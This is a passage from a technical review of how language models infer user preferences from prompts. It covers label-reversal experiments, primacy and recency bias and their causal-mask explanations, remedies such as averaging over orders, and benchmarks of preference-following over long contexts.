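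More recent results for small models conflict. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights couldn't reliably learn reversed labels from a few examples. All the models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) could, including some with about 1.3 billion weights. The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to follow reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona, so the four pairs in Wang's prompts may have been too few.

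None of these experiments reverses preference labels in the prompt of a current frontier model. Kwon and colleagues report testing no models above 100 billion weights, and Monea's largest had 72 billion. Larger models do copy from their prompts. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents, including ones built on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, closely follow past attempts at similar tasks, and that storing attempts indiscriminately leads them to repeat errors. But a model that copies may also use the labels. Testing this would require no training, only a long prompt of one person's labeled pairs, a copy with the labels reversed, and new questions on which the same person has compared answers.

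## Do the first items in a prompt count for too much?

A model that uses preference labels can still draw the wrong conclusion if it gives some labels extra weight because of their position. Primacy bias gives items near the start of the prompt more influence than their content warrants, and recency bias does the same for items near the end. If either bias is strong, putting the same items in a different order could change the preference the model learns.

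### When order should matter

Suppose a person has a fixed taste θ, and each label y depends only on that taste and the two answers being compared. The probability of all the labels is then a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) = P(y₁ | θ) × … × P(yₙ | θ)

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so an ideal learner reaches the same conclusion about θ however the pairs are arranged. For the earlier user who was equally likely to prefer short or long answers, each label changed the odds by a factor of 5.25. Two labels for short answers and two for long ones therefore cancel out in any order, leaving a 50% probability that the user prefers short answers.

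If tastes change, later labels should count for more. Suppose the same user has a 10% chance of switching taste from one comparison to the next. After two labels for short answers followed by two for long ones, the probability that the user now prefers long answers is 82%. If the labels for long answers come first, it is 18%.

If a person's taste may have changed, a model should give recent labels somewhat more weight. Giving the earliest labels more weight is harder to justify, because if taste is equally likely to change at any time, an old label is never more informative about the person's current taste than an equally clear new one. Early items would deserve extra weight only if their position were informative, for example because people tend to put their most important instruction first.

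Many experiments on position swap the answers a judge compares, or move a whole block of examples to another part of the prompt, without changing the order of the examples. These results are only indirect evidence about whether earlier examples count for more, because a judge that favours the first of two answers might still give equal weight to every example in its prompt.

### Evidence for primacy

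*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 304 questions about food, family and leisure, such as what people usually eat for breakfast. Each question had four reasonable options from different cultures. In one version, the prompt also listed a fact about each option, such as that porridge is a common breakfast in West Java. The team rotated the facts and the options separately, so each option's fact came first equally often. If the order of the facts made no difference, 25% of a model's choices would be the option whose fact came first.

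| Model | Chose the option whose fact came first | Chose the same culture in all four orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 34.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.2% | 36.3% |

Every model favoured the first fact, but to very different degrees. GPT-5.4 Nano followed it as often as a model would if it chose the first fact regardless of content on 23% of questions and ignored the order on the rest. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the equivalent figure is 4%.

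This experiment measures the models' own default preferences, since the facts describe the options and don't show what any user likes. Adding the facts hardly changed how often the models chose each culture overall, so the models may have relied on order because the facts gave them little reason to prefer one culture. Clear evidence about a user's taste might weaken this effect.

Few-shot classification is closer to preference learning, because the prompt contains labeled examples. Cho and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Understanding Primacy Effects in Large Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied primacy in this setting with a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. They propose that the model uses particular features for the meaning of the first example. Some of these features support the first example's label. Others become active when later text contradicts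 that label, and they strengthen the alternatives. Changing some of the features had causal effects linked to primacy, which supports this explanation. The first example may therefore serve as a reference point for the later ones, rather than simply counting for more.

Some older evidence for primacy is weaker than it looks. In a 2023 experiment, ChatGPT tended to choose categories near the start of a list. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, points out that the categories were always numbered in order. ChatGPT might just have favoured small numbers, which are more common in text than large ones.

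### Judges that favour one position

*When the Judge Acts* (2026) asked a Qwen model to choose the best of several images. Even when the labels were codes unrelated to order, the model chose the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if position had no effect. Numbering therefore can't explain this result.

Other judges vary widely in how much the order of the texts affects their choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzes experiments in which models chose between two texts, one by a person and one by a model. The share of choices that depended on which text came first ranged from 8% to 84% across runs, with a median of 40%.

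A bias toward the first item can hide a real preference, because a judge that always picks the first text will choose each side half the time once the order is balanced. Llama 3.1 70B chose product descriptions it had written itself in 63% of trials. Among the items where it made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own 83% of the time.

The direction of the bias can change too. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models comparing résumés or colours favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when the options were worse. If this also happens when models judge answers, a correction that assumes they always favour the first answer would make some comparisons worse.

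These three studies test which option a model chooses from a set, but not whether it gives too much weight to the first example of what a person prefers.

### Evidence that later items can count for more

Programming attempts provide the strongest evidence against a general rule of primacy. In their test of copying, Kwon and colleagues also moved the worst or the best of the ten attempts to the start or the end of the list, without changing its content or reward. The table shows how often new programs matched it:

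| Position of the attempt | Programs matching the worst | Programs matching the best |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| First | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

The best attempt's figure rose from 3.0% to 5.5% when it was first in the list and to 13.2% when it was last. With 500 new programs per condition, the smaller increase is of borderline statistical significance, but the larger one is much too big to be chance. The larger increase is also several times the size of any effect of changing a reward in the same experiments.

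The worst attempt barely benefited from either position. This may be because the model can recognize a good program without the reward, and a late position makes it more likely to copy a program it already favours. If preference prompts worked the same way, a late example would reinforce the model's existing preferences more than it would teach new ones. But these tasks have checkable answers, so they can't show whether that happens.

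Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, looked inside three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Their prompts listed short sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. In the model they studied most closely, about 90 attention heads look up the labels of sentences similar to the new one. These heads give more attention to later examples. The attention score rises by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first label to the last, which multiplies the attention weight by 1.6 to 2.3. Belonging to the right class adds only 0.2 to 0.4 to a label's score in a single head, so position can affect such a head more than content does.

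About two dozen other heads make the model less likely to choose whichever label came last. When Gao and Gao switched these heads off, the model favoured the most recent label. With the heads on, reordering the examples didn't change the average log-odds of the right label, but it changed the log-odds by more than 1 on half of the prompts. The log-odds averaged 0.68 on prompts with twelve examples, which corresponds to a 66% chance of the right label against the wrong one. Lowering them by 1 would cut that chance to 42%, so reordering can change the model's answers to individual questions even when it has no effect on average.

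### The missing test on preference pairs

There seem to be very few, if any, published experiments that reorder one person's preference pairs. Wang and colleagues, who developed P-TTT, suggest a related problem, which is that models may fail to connect the labels "chosen" and "rejected" with the right answers, especially in long prompts. However, their label-flip test changes the meaning of the examples, which a test of order has to keep the same.

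Researchers could test this simply by putting a person's labeled pairs in the prompt in many different orders and measuring how much the predictions for new questions vary. They could also move one informative pair from the start to the middle and the end. A prompt with two labels for short answers and two for long ones would be especially useful, because the right prediction for a stable user is a 50% chance of preferring the short answer, whatever the order. Predictions that favored the earlier labels would show primacy, while recency would show up as a tilt toward the later ones.

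The test would also need to vary which answer comes first within each pair. If the preferred answer always comes first, a model that favours first answers could seem to have learned from the labels.

### How the causal mask favours early tokens

Part of the explanation is causal masking, which lets each token in a transformer draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If each of four tokens divides its attention equally among the tokens it can draw on, then after one layer the last position is an equal mixture of all four.

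The second layer averages these mixtures. The first position still contains only token 1, while token 1 makes up half of the second position, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Its share of the last position after two layers is therefore

¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 25/48, or about 0.52

Token 4 is present only in the last position, where its share was a quarter, so the second layer reduces its influence to 1/16. The table shows how each token's influence on the last position changes with the design of the network:

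| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Three layers | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Two layers, half of each token passed on unchanged | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Two layers, attention halved for each step back | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that this tendency doesn't depend on equal attention. In a network made only of attention layers, with limits on the size of its weights, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. This happens because softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so early tokens gain more indirect routes to the end with each added layer.

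For long prompts, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived a formula for the case of equal attention. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt and H is the number of layers, the density of influence at x is

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With two layers, the first tenth of the prompt has 33% of the influence and the last tenth has 0.5%. With three layers, the first tenth has 60%.

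### What pulls towards later tokens

Real transformers have dozens of layers, but the first token doesn't end up with all the influence, partly because residual connections add each layer's output to what the token already contained. Part of the last token can therefore pass through the network without mixing with the others. In the fourth row of the table, where half of each token passes through every layer unchanged, token 4 has the most influence and token 3 the least. This is a small version of the U-shaped pattern in which models use the middle of a prompt least well.

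The balance still depends on depth. A third layer of the same kind raises token 1's influence from 0.26 to 0.38 and lowers token 4's from 0.39 to 0.24. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a fixed mixture, the first token's influence eventually dominates as layers are added. This doesn't happen if attention's total contribution across all the layers is small enough.

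They also estimated the mixture for each layer of real models and compared each token's predicted influence with its measured influence, in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The gap between the predicted and measured profiles reflects how much influence would have to move, and how far, to make them match. It averaged 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. This strongly supports the explanation of influence, but a token's influence is not the same as the weight a model gives to a piece of evidence.

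Position encodings, which tell the network how far apart tokens are, usually pull towards recent tokens too. In the last row of the table, attention halves with each step back. With a single layer, token 4 would have 53% of the influence, but with two layers token 3 has slightly more than token 4. Wu and colleagues derived a general formula for the distance at which influence is highest:

distance = t / (eᵐ − 1)

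t is the number of layers after the first, and m is how fast the attention score falls with distance. If attention halves at each step, m = ln 2, so the distance equals t and each extra layer moves the peak back by one token. Most influence can therefore come from the middle, even though every layer favours nearby tokens.

RoPE, a widely used encoding that rotates the vectors behind the attention scores, has a weaker effect of the same kind. It makes no difference before training, because rotating random vectors leaves them random. Chowdhury found nearly the same U-shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network with and without RoPE. Masking and residual connections must therefore produce part of the shape before the model has seen any text.

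The trained version kept the U-shape but also had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents. A prompt full of examples has many such boundaries, so a label's influence may depend on its position within its own example as well as in the whole prompt. Chowdhury doesn't claim that these measurements of influence predict how well a model retrieves information.

### What training adds

Wu and colleagues trained small networks to look up an item's label in a list of eight. Deeper networks favoured early items even when the answer was equally likely to be in any position during training. When the training answers were only in the first and last positions, networks with position encodings did worst on items in the middle.

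Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small language models from scratch on tests from research on human memory, using lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to repeat the whole list in any order tended to start with the first items. Models that had to repeat only the last few items recalled the end best. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the two ends of the list best and the middle worst. A larger Llama model, with about 1 billion weights, recalled the combined lists almost perfectly, but it still tended to start from the beginning or the end.

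The same study found no primacy in T5, an encoder-decoder model. T5's encoder has no causal mask, so every word in the list can draw on every other word. In the four-token example, removing the mask gives each token a share of 0.25 however many layers there are, so the first item has no structural advantage for training to build on.

Processing text in order doesn't always produce primacy. In Salvatore's experiments, a recurrent network that processed the list from start to finish favoured the first items. Morita tested other networks on whether particular numbers had appeared in a list. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, was equally accurate at all positions, while a structured state-space model, a newer design without attention, was most accurate on the earliest numbers. The tasks differed, which may explain why Salvatore's recurrent network showed primacy and Morita's LSTM didn't.

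Trained transformers also develop attention sinks, which are tokens, usually at the start, that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head still has to assign them somewhere when no token is relevant. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted layers with strong sinks, primacy disappeared, but recall of the whole list became worse. Models that only had to repeat the last few items were not significantly affected. Removing sinks to correct the bias would therefore harm tasks that depend on recalling the whole list.

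Heavy attention to the first token, called an attention sink, can mean that a head is ignoring the examples, including the first one. In the classification prompts that Gao and Gao used, heads put attention on the first token when they were not attending to any of the labels. One head gave it 91% of its attention when no label appeared twice. In a typical chat prompt, the first token is a formatting marker or part of the system prompt, not part of a preference pair, so a sink there doesn't mean that the first example gets too much weight.

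### Averaging over orders

The most direct remedy is to run the model with the examples in several orders and average its predictions. If order shifts the log-odds randomly with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over four random orders reduces it to 0.5, and averaging over 16 reduces it to 0.25. Using every order is impossible in practice, because twelve examples can be arranged in about 479 million ways. Twelve rotations of the list put each example in each position once, but most examples keep the same neighbours.

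Shuffling the examples once before each call takes less compute. It prevents the same example from always having the best position, but it doesn't make any single answer more reliable, because each call still uses one arbitrary order.

Averaging also multiplies the cost. In the earlier example of 30,000 tokens of preference examples and a million calls, cached input for Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7,500. Using four fixed orders, each with its own cache, would raise that to $30,000, plus the price of four times as many outputs. Using a new random order for every call would lose most of the savings from caching, because caching works only when prompts begin with the same text.

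Another option is to accept a judge's choice only if it stays the same when the options change places. *When the Judge Acts* tested this with a simple prompt that asked only for the best image. The judge chose the same image in every order on 46% of prompts. Its average advantage over random choice was 0.123 on those prompts and 0.047 on all of them, which implies that it did no better than chance on the other 54%. Agreement between orders is therefore a useful sign that a judgment depends on content, but here it left more than half of the questions undecided.

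A program could also reorder the preference pairs in a judge's prompt and trust only predictions that don't change. This would detect sensitivity to order, but it would miss a model that ignores the labels and gives the same answer every time. A label-flip test would still be necessary to catch that.

Averaging is harder when the model writes text, because a program can't average four essays. If the program has access to the model's next-token probabilities, it can average them at each token across four prompts that put the items in different orders. Otherwise, the model can write one answer for each order and a judge can choose among them. The judge then needs to see the answers in different orders too.

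### Fewer examples or a summary

Using fewer examples does not reliably reduce the effect of their order, unless only one is left. A shorter prompt may help by leaving out irrelevant or misleading examples, but it can also make the order of the rest matter more, as Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues found in classification.

Summaries can lead to less copying than raw examples. In the copying test by Kwon and colleagues, a written summary lowered the share of new programs matching the worst attempt from 2.5% to 0.5%, and the share matching the best from 3.0% to 1.9%. For preferences, a summary could help a model learn what a person likes without copying the example answers. But the experiment did not test whether the order of the attempts affected the result.

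A summary can also preserve the bias it is meant to remove. If a model gives too much weight to the first pairs it reads, the rules it writes will probably reflect those pairs. Developers could have the model write rules from the same pairs in several orders and keep the rules that recur. Checking the rules on other labeled pairs, as Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka did, would also help remove a rule that came from one prominent example.

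### Moving the examples

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved a block of five examples without changing their order. They put the block at the start or end of the system prompt, or just before or after the user's question. They tested ten open models on eight tasks, including classification, mathematics and summarization, but not human preference.

One paper found that putting the examples at the start of the prompt usually gave the best and most stable results, with gains of up to 6 points. Putting them after the question changed more than 30% of answers on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. The paper gives conflicting figures for the largest change in accuracy, 20 points in one passage and 50 in another, so the general pattern is more reliable than the largest reported changes.

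These results are weak evidence of primacy, because placing a block of examples after the question changes more than the block's distance from the start of the prompt. Under causal masking, the question's tokens can't draw on examples that come later. The last text before the answer is also an example instead of the question, which could confuse the model.

Larger models generally changed their answers less when the examples moved, but there were large exceptions. On school mathematics, 21.5% of Llama 3 70B's answers improved with examples at the start, compared with 88% with examples after the question. A developer would need to test the position for each model and task. For preferences shared by all users, the start of the system prompt is a sensible default because every call then begins with the same text, which can be cached.

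The programming results suggest putting the most useful example last in the block, next to the question. Han's retrieval method did this with answers to open requests, although the experiment didn't measure how much the order contributed. If developers arrange the pairs by date, recent labels also get more weight, but position is a crude way to represent changing tastes. Adding dates and telling the model that recent choices matter more would at least explain the extra weight.

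### Removing order from the calculation

Other remedies change the model. For example, if the summaries of the answers are held fixed, P-TTT's updates to its fast weights don't depend on the order of the pairs. Developers can also train a model to give the same prediction when the same examples are reordered.

Developers could also change the attention mask. A prefix mask lets all the tokens in an opening block attend to one another in both directions, as in T5's encoder. Wu and colleagues proved that with this mask, every token in the block keeps some influence as the network gets deeper, so the first token no longer dominates alone. The proof doesn't guarantee equal influence, and position encodings could still favour some pairs. Most chat models use causal masks, so developers would have to train a model for this design and lose some of the convenience of changing only the prompt.

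## How well preferences hold over long contexts

In the experiments on order, the examples were fairly close to the question. In ordinary use, someone may mention a preference once, talk about other things for weeks, and then ask a question where that preference matters. The model has to find the old remark and recognize, without being told, that it is relevant.

### One remark, then unrelated conversation

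In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced PrefEval, an early test of how well models follow preferences over long contexts. They wrote 1,000 preferences and paired each with a later question to which an ordinary answer would probably violate the preference. For example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Between the preference and the question, the team inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of other people's chats with language models. A Claude model judged whether each answer respected the preference and was still useful.

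Most models scored below 10% after only ten turns of unrelated chat, or about 3,000 tokens. The team also tried adding a sentence before the question that told the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. These are the results for questions about restaurants:

| Model | 3,000 tokens | 3,000 with reminder | 103,000 tokens | 103,000 with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
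| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At 3,000 tokens, Gemini could clearly find the preference but seldom used it without a reminder. At 103,000 tokens the reminder no longer helped, probably because Gemini could no longer find the preference. o1-preview could still find it at that length, but needed a reminder to look. All three models are now old, but failing to find a preference and failing to use it without a reminder need different remedies.

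A model may follow a preference more reliably when the conversation contains several preferences instead of just one. When Zhao and colleagues added preferences on other topics, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the one being tested more often. Even adding an earlier preference that contradicted it helped. Zhao and colleagues suspect that repeated mentions of preferences draw the model's attention to all of them.

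Training can also teach a model to use preferences stated earlier in the prompt, without storing each user's preferences in its weights. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples with up to ten unrelated turns between the preference and the question. On new topics, the fine-tuned model followed preferences better than the original model did with any prompting method, and the benefit extended to conversations of 70 turns.

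### Hints spread over a long history

People don't always state their preferences outright. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li et al., March 2026) introduced a test with 100 invented users, each with ten preferences. GPT-4.1 wrote conversations in which the user expresses each preference in four ways: stating it directly, mentioning it while discussing something else, implying it through tone, and revealing it through experiences over several sessions. In one example of the last kind, a user is willing to try the gym, later can't stick with it, and finally enjoys a dance class.

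A second Claude model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general usefulness. Scores fell as the preferences were expressed less directly. To test the effect of context length, the team used preferences revealed through experience, in histories of about 2,000, 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000 tokens. Scores also fell as the histories grew longer, mainly for awareness and agreement.

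A fifth version kept the history at 142,000 tokens but placed 105,000 tokens of unrelated sessions after all the personal content. Scores fell further, so the distance between the clue and the question matters as well as the total length.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini got significantly worse at all four steps, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the first three. Qwen3-235B declined significantly only between 2,000 and 37,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not decline significantly at any step. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models with flatter results rarely used the preferences in free answers, so their performance had little room to fall. The flatter results therefore don't mean that these models remembered the preferences better.

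The hints were clear enough for Gemini to use. When given only the relevant sessions, it correctly judged whether a single suggestion suited the user 95% to 97% of the time, compared with 55% when given no conversation and 50% for guessing. Its difficulty with the full history therefore came from not finding the hints or not using them.

Guo and colleagues also asked models about tastes that users had never expressed but that followed from tastes they had. For instance, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for ethical reasons may want eco-friendly cleaning products. Models did worse on these questions. This is a serious limitation for learning a person's tastes from a prompt, since no history can cover every future request.

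### Standing rules compared with personal tastes

Developers can write a general standard of conduct as an instruction, so it is usually easier to state than a taste. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested such instructions on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rule required exactly three bullet points in every answer, and later questions invited longer answers. An answer passed only if it followed the rule and completed the new task.

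The average pass rate was 90.9% at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth. These averages imply about 79 failures in 875 answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a pass rate of 62.4%, produced 47 of them. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule correctly when asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so checking only whether a model remembers its instructions would miss most of these failures.

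The results are much better than PrefEval's, partly because the models are newer. The wording probably matters too, because an instruction for the rest of the conversation specifies when it applies, while a model given "I don't like jazz" has to work that out. Twelve turns is a short conversation, but smaller tests of up to 50 turns showed the same gap between remembering and complying. A 9% failure rate may be acceptable for a rule about bullet points, but it would be far too high for a safety rule that exists only in the prompt.

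Even the newest models have trouble with real people's preferences. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. For the benchmark, 42 people logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. About half of each history consists of synthetic events that the researchers added to fill gaps in the logs.

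The models averaged 34.8% with no information about the person and 47.2% with the full log, where guessing would score 25%. The best score from the log alone was 55.0%. General knowledge of what people like therefore raised scores about 10 points above chance, and weeks of evidence about the individual added only another 12. Someone writing a prompt can rely on that general knowledge for common standards but not for unusual tastes.

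GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2%, the highest score in the study, when it was also given a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of the survey whose answers it had to predict. A real assistant wouldn't have that summary. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since people might answer some questions differently on another day.

### Preferences applied where they don't fit

An assistant can also follow a preference when it shouldn't. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. In both situations of a pair, the user makes the same request and still holds the same preference. The preference should guide the answer in one but not in the other, because of something like a tight budget or a companion with different needs.

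In one task, the model chose among four prepared replies. In the other, it wrote its own answer, and a DeepSeek model judged whether the answer used the preference and suited the situation. These are the results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
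| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In one pair of situations, a user at a market counter wants a coffee recommendation, and the stored preference is for single-origin pour-overs only. In the second situation, the user has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when choosing from prepared replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it began with "Skip the urn" and told the user to get coffee at another shop later.

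Some coffee lovers would agree with that advice. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on when the preference should apply in 200 revised pairs, but they were judging the wishes of an invented user, so there was no real person to ask. Even if some labels are debatable, that can't easily explain why the models used the preference in both answers so often.

Long prompts don't explain this problem either, because each prompt contained only 16 stored memories and a few turns of conversation. Cutting the list to five memories didn't consistently help when models chose among replies. A stricter instruction, explaining that a preference can be true without being applicable, lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate of using the preference in both written answers from 71.0% to 54.0%. Its share of successful pairs rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. But when choosing among replies, most models given this instruction also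 used the preference less often where it fit.

This failure matters more for tastes than for a general standard such as honesty, which should hold in nearly every situation. Tastes have many exceptions that people seldom think to mention. Preference pairs drawn from ordinary situations would not show those exceptions, no matter how many pairs the prompt contained.

### Retrieval and written profiles

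A program can search a long history for the exchanges closest in meaning to the current question, much as Han's system did with example answers, so that the model doesn't have to rely on the whole history. In PrefEval, this kind of retrieval gave the best results for most models.

Guo and colleagues retrieved the five closest exchanges and placed them next to the question. At 142,000 tokens, this worked about as well as a reminder for the GPT-5 models and better for Qwen and Gemini. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval was best for the GPT-5 models too. The full history stayed in the prompt and retrieval added about 1,200 tokens, so the improvement can't have come from a shorter prompt. It must have come from putting the evidence beside the question or from telling the model that the evidence mattered.

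The same approach works with preference pairs. One prompt in *EpiPersona* (2026) gives a judge model some of the user's past choices, each with the conversation and both answers, and asks which of two new answers the user would choose. Retrieval suits personal tastes because a user's choices about recipes are little help in predicting how they want code explained. In JARVIS-Bench, giving three GPT-5 models only a person's leisure events raised their accuracy on leisure questions by 20.8 points compared with giving them no history.

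However, search can retrieve preferences that are on topic but don't apply. In PairPref, a relevance filter marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. Search also works poorly when no single exchange contains the preference, as with the user who gradually gave up on the gym.

A written profile can combine such scattered clues. *P-GenRM* (2026) has a prompt that turns a user's chosen and rejected answers into a description of their preferences in the current kind of situation, then into weighted criteria for scoring new answers. Guo and colleagues tried a related system called Mem0, which extracts and combines information from past conversations. They compared it with plain retrieval on one Qwen model, scoring awareness of the preference from 1 to 5:

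| How the user expressed the preference | Retrieval | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Tone | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Experiences over several sessions | 3.70 | 4.29 |

As expected, Mem0's advantage is on preferences that no single sentence states. The experiment was small, but it supports summarizing a person's history before the question arrives. However, a mistake in the summary can affect many later answers, so users should be able to read and correct it.

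### Choosing among fixed prompts

Developers can avoid long histories by writing a few prompts and learning which one each user likes. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called TutorDuel. It has six prompts for a tutor, including one for rigorous proofs, one for guiding questions and one for short cheat sheets. Each student asks 24 questions. For each question, the system shows answers from two of the prompts and records which answer the student prefers.

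The benchmark measures regret, or how much worse the two answers are than the best one available:

regret = 2 × U(best) − U(first shown) − U(second shown)

U is how much the student values an answer, on a scale up to 1. Suppose the best answer is worth 1.0, the next best 0.9 and another 0.5. Showing the 1.0 and 0.5 answers gives a regret of 0.5. The system must show two different answers, so even the best pair gives a regret of 0.1, and the excess regret is 0.4.

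Their method, CODuel, learns from earlier students as well as the current one.

1. It starts with an estimate of the new student's tastes based on completed sessions.
2. For each question, it shows a pair of answers that should be good, or whose comparison should reveal something useful for later questions.
3. It updates the estimate after every choice.
4. When the session ends, it adds the choices to its model of the whole population.

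CODuel uses data from earlier students only while that data improves its predictions. The table shows how much of the excess regret from random pairs each method removed, for three groups of new students:

| Method | Hand-written profiles | Mixed traits | Mixed traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two prompts for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Learning from each student alone | 30% | 27% | 28% |
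| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best settings for each student, found in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Using one style for everyone did little better than choosing at random, so matching these tastes required personalization. Other people's preferences were still useful as a starting point. However, a language model played all the students. Two authors checked 204 comparisons, and the model's choices matched one author's 74% of the time and the other's 73%, while the two authors agreed with each other 69.6% of the time.

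Puech and colleagues point out that the style a student prefers may not be the one that helps them learn. A developer can use fixed prompts to deal with this, by putting the same rules about accuracy and safety in all six and letting the student's choices affect only the style. But the system then can't satisfy a preference that none of the prompts covers.

### What training on longer windows can cost

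Larger context windows may reduce quality as well as use more tokens. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of books, changing only the context window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on language understanding and on questions answered from memory peaked at around 2,048 tokens and then declined. The models predicted ordinary text best with a window of around 8,192 tokens.

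Their explanation is that a model needs to store less information in its weights when the training text already supplies it. They prove that the minimum information the weights must hold to reach a given accuracy can't increase as the context grows, because a model can always ignore the extra text. This shows that a model could store less, but not that training will make it do so. The largest model they trained from scratch had 750 million weights, so the best context window for a frontier model could be very different.

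A second experiment is closer to the problem of preferences. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, law, economics and psychology, with eight documents in every prompt. Models trained with documents on the question's subject made better use of helpful documents but did worse with misleading documents or none, which the team calls "context addiction".

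None of these experiments involved human preferences, but the same trade-off could arise when developers train a model to rely on a user's history. The model might infer the user's tastes more accurately but also be easier to mislead with a false or outdated profile. That risk may be worth accepting for personal tastes, which the model can't know any other way. If the model must follow a rule even when the prompt is empty or hostile, developers should include training examples that leave the rule out of the prompt but still require the model to follow it.
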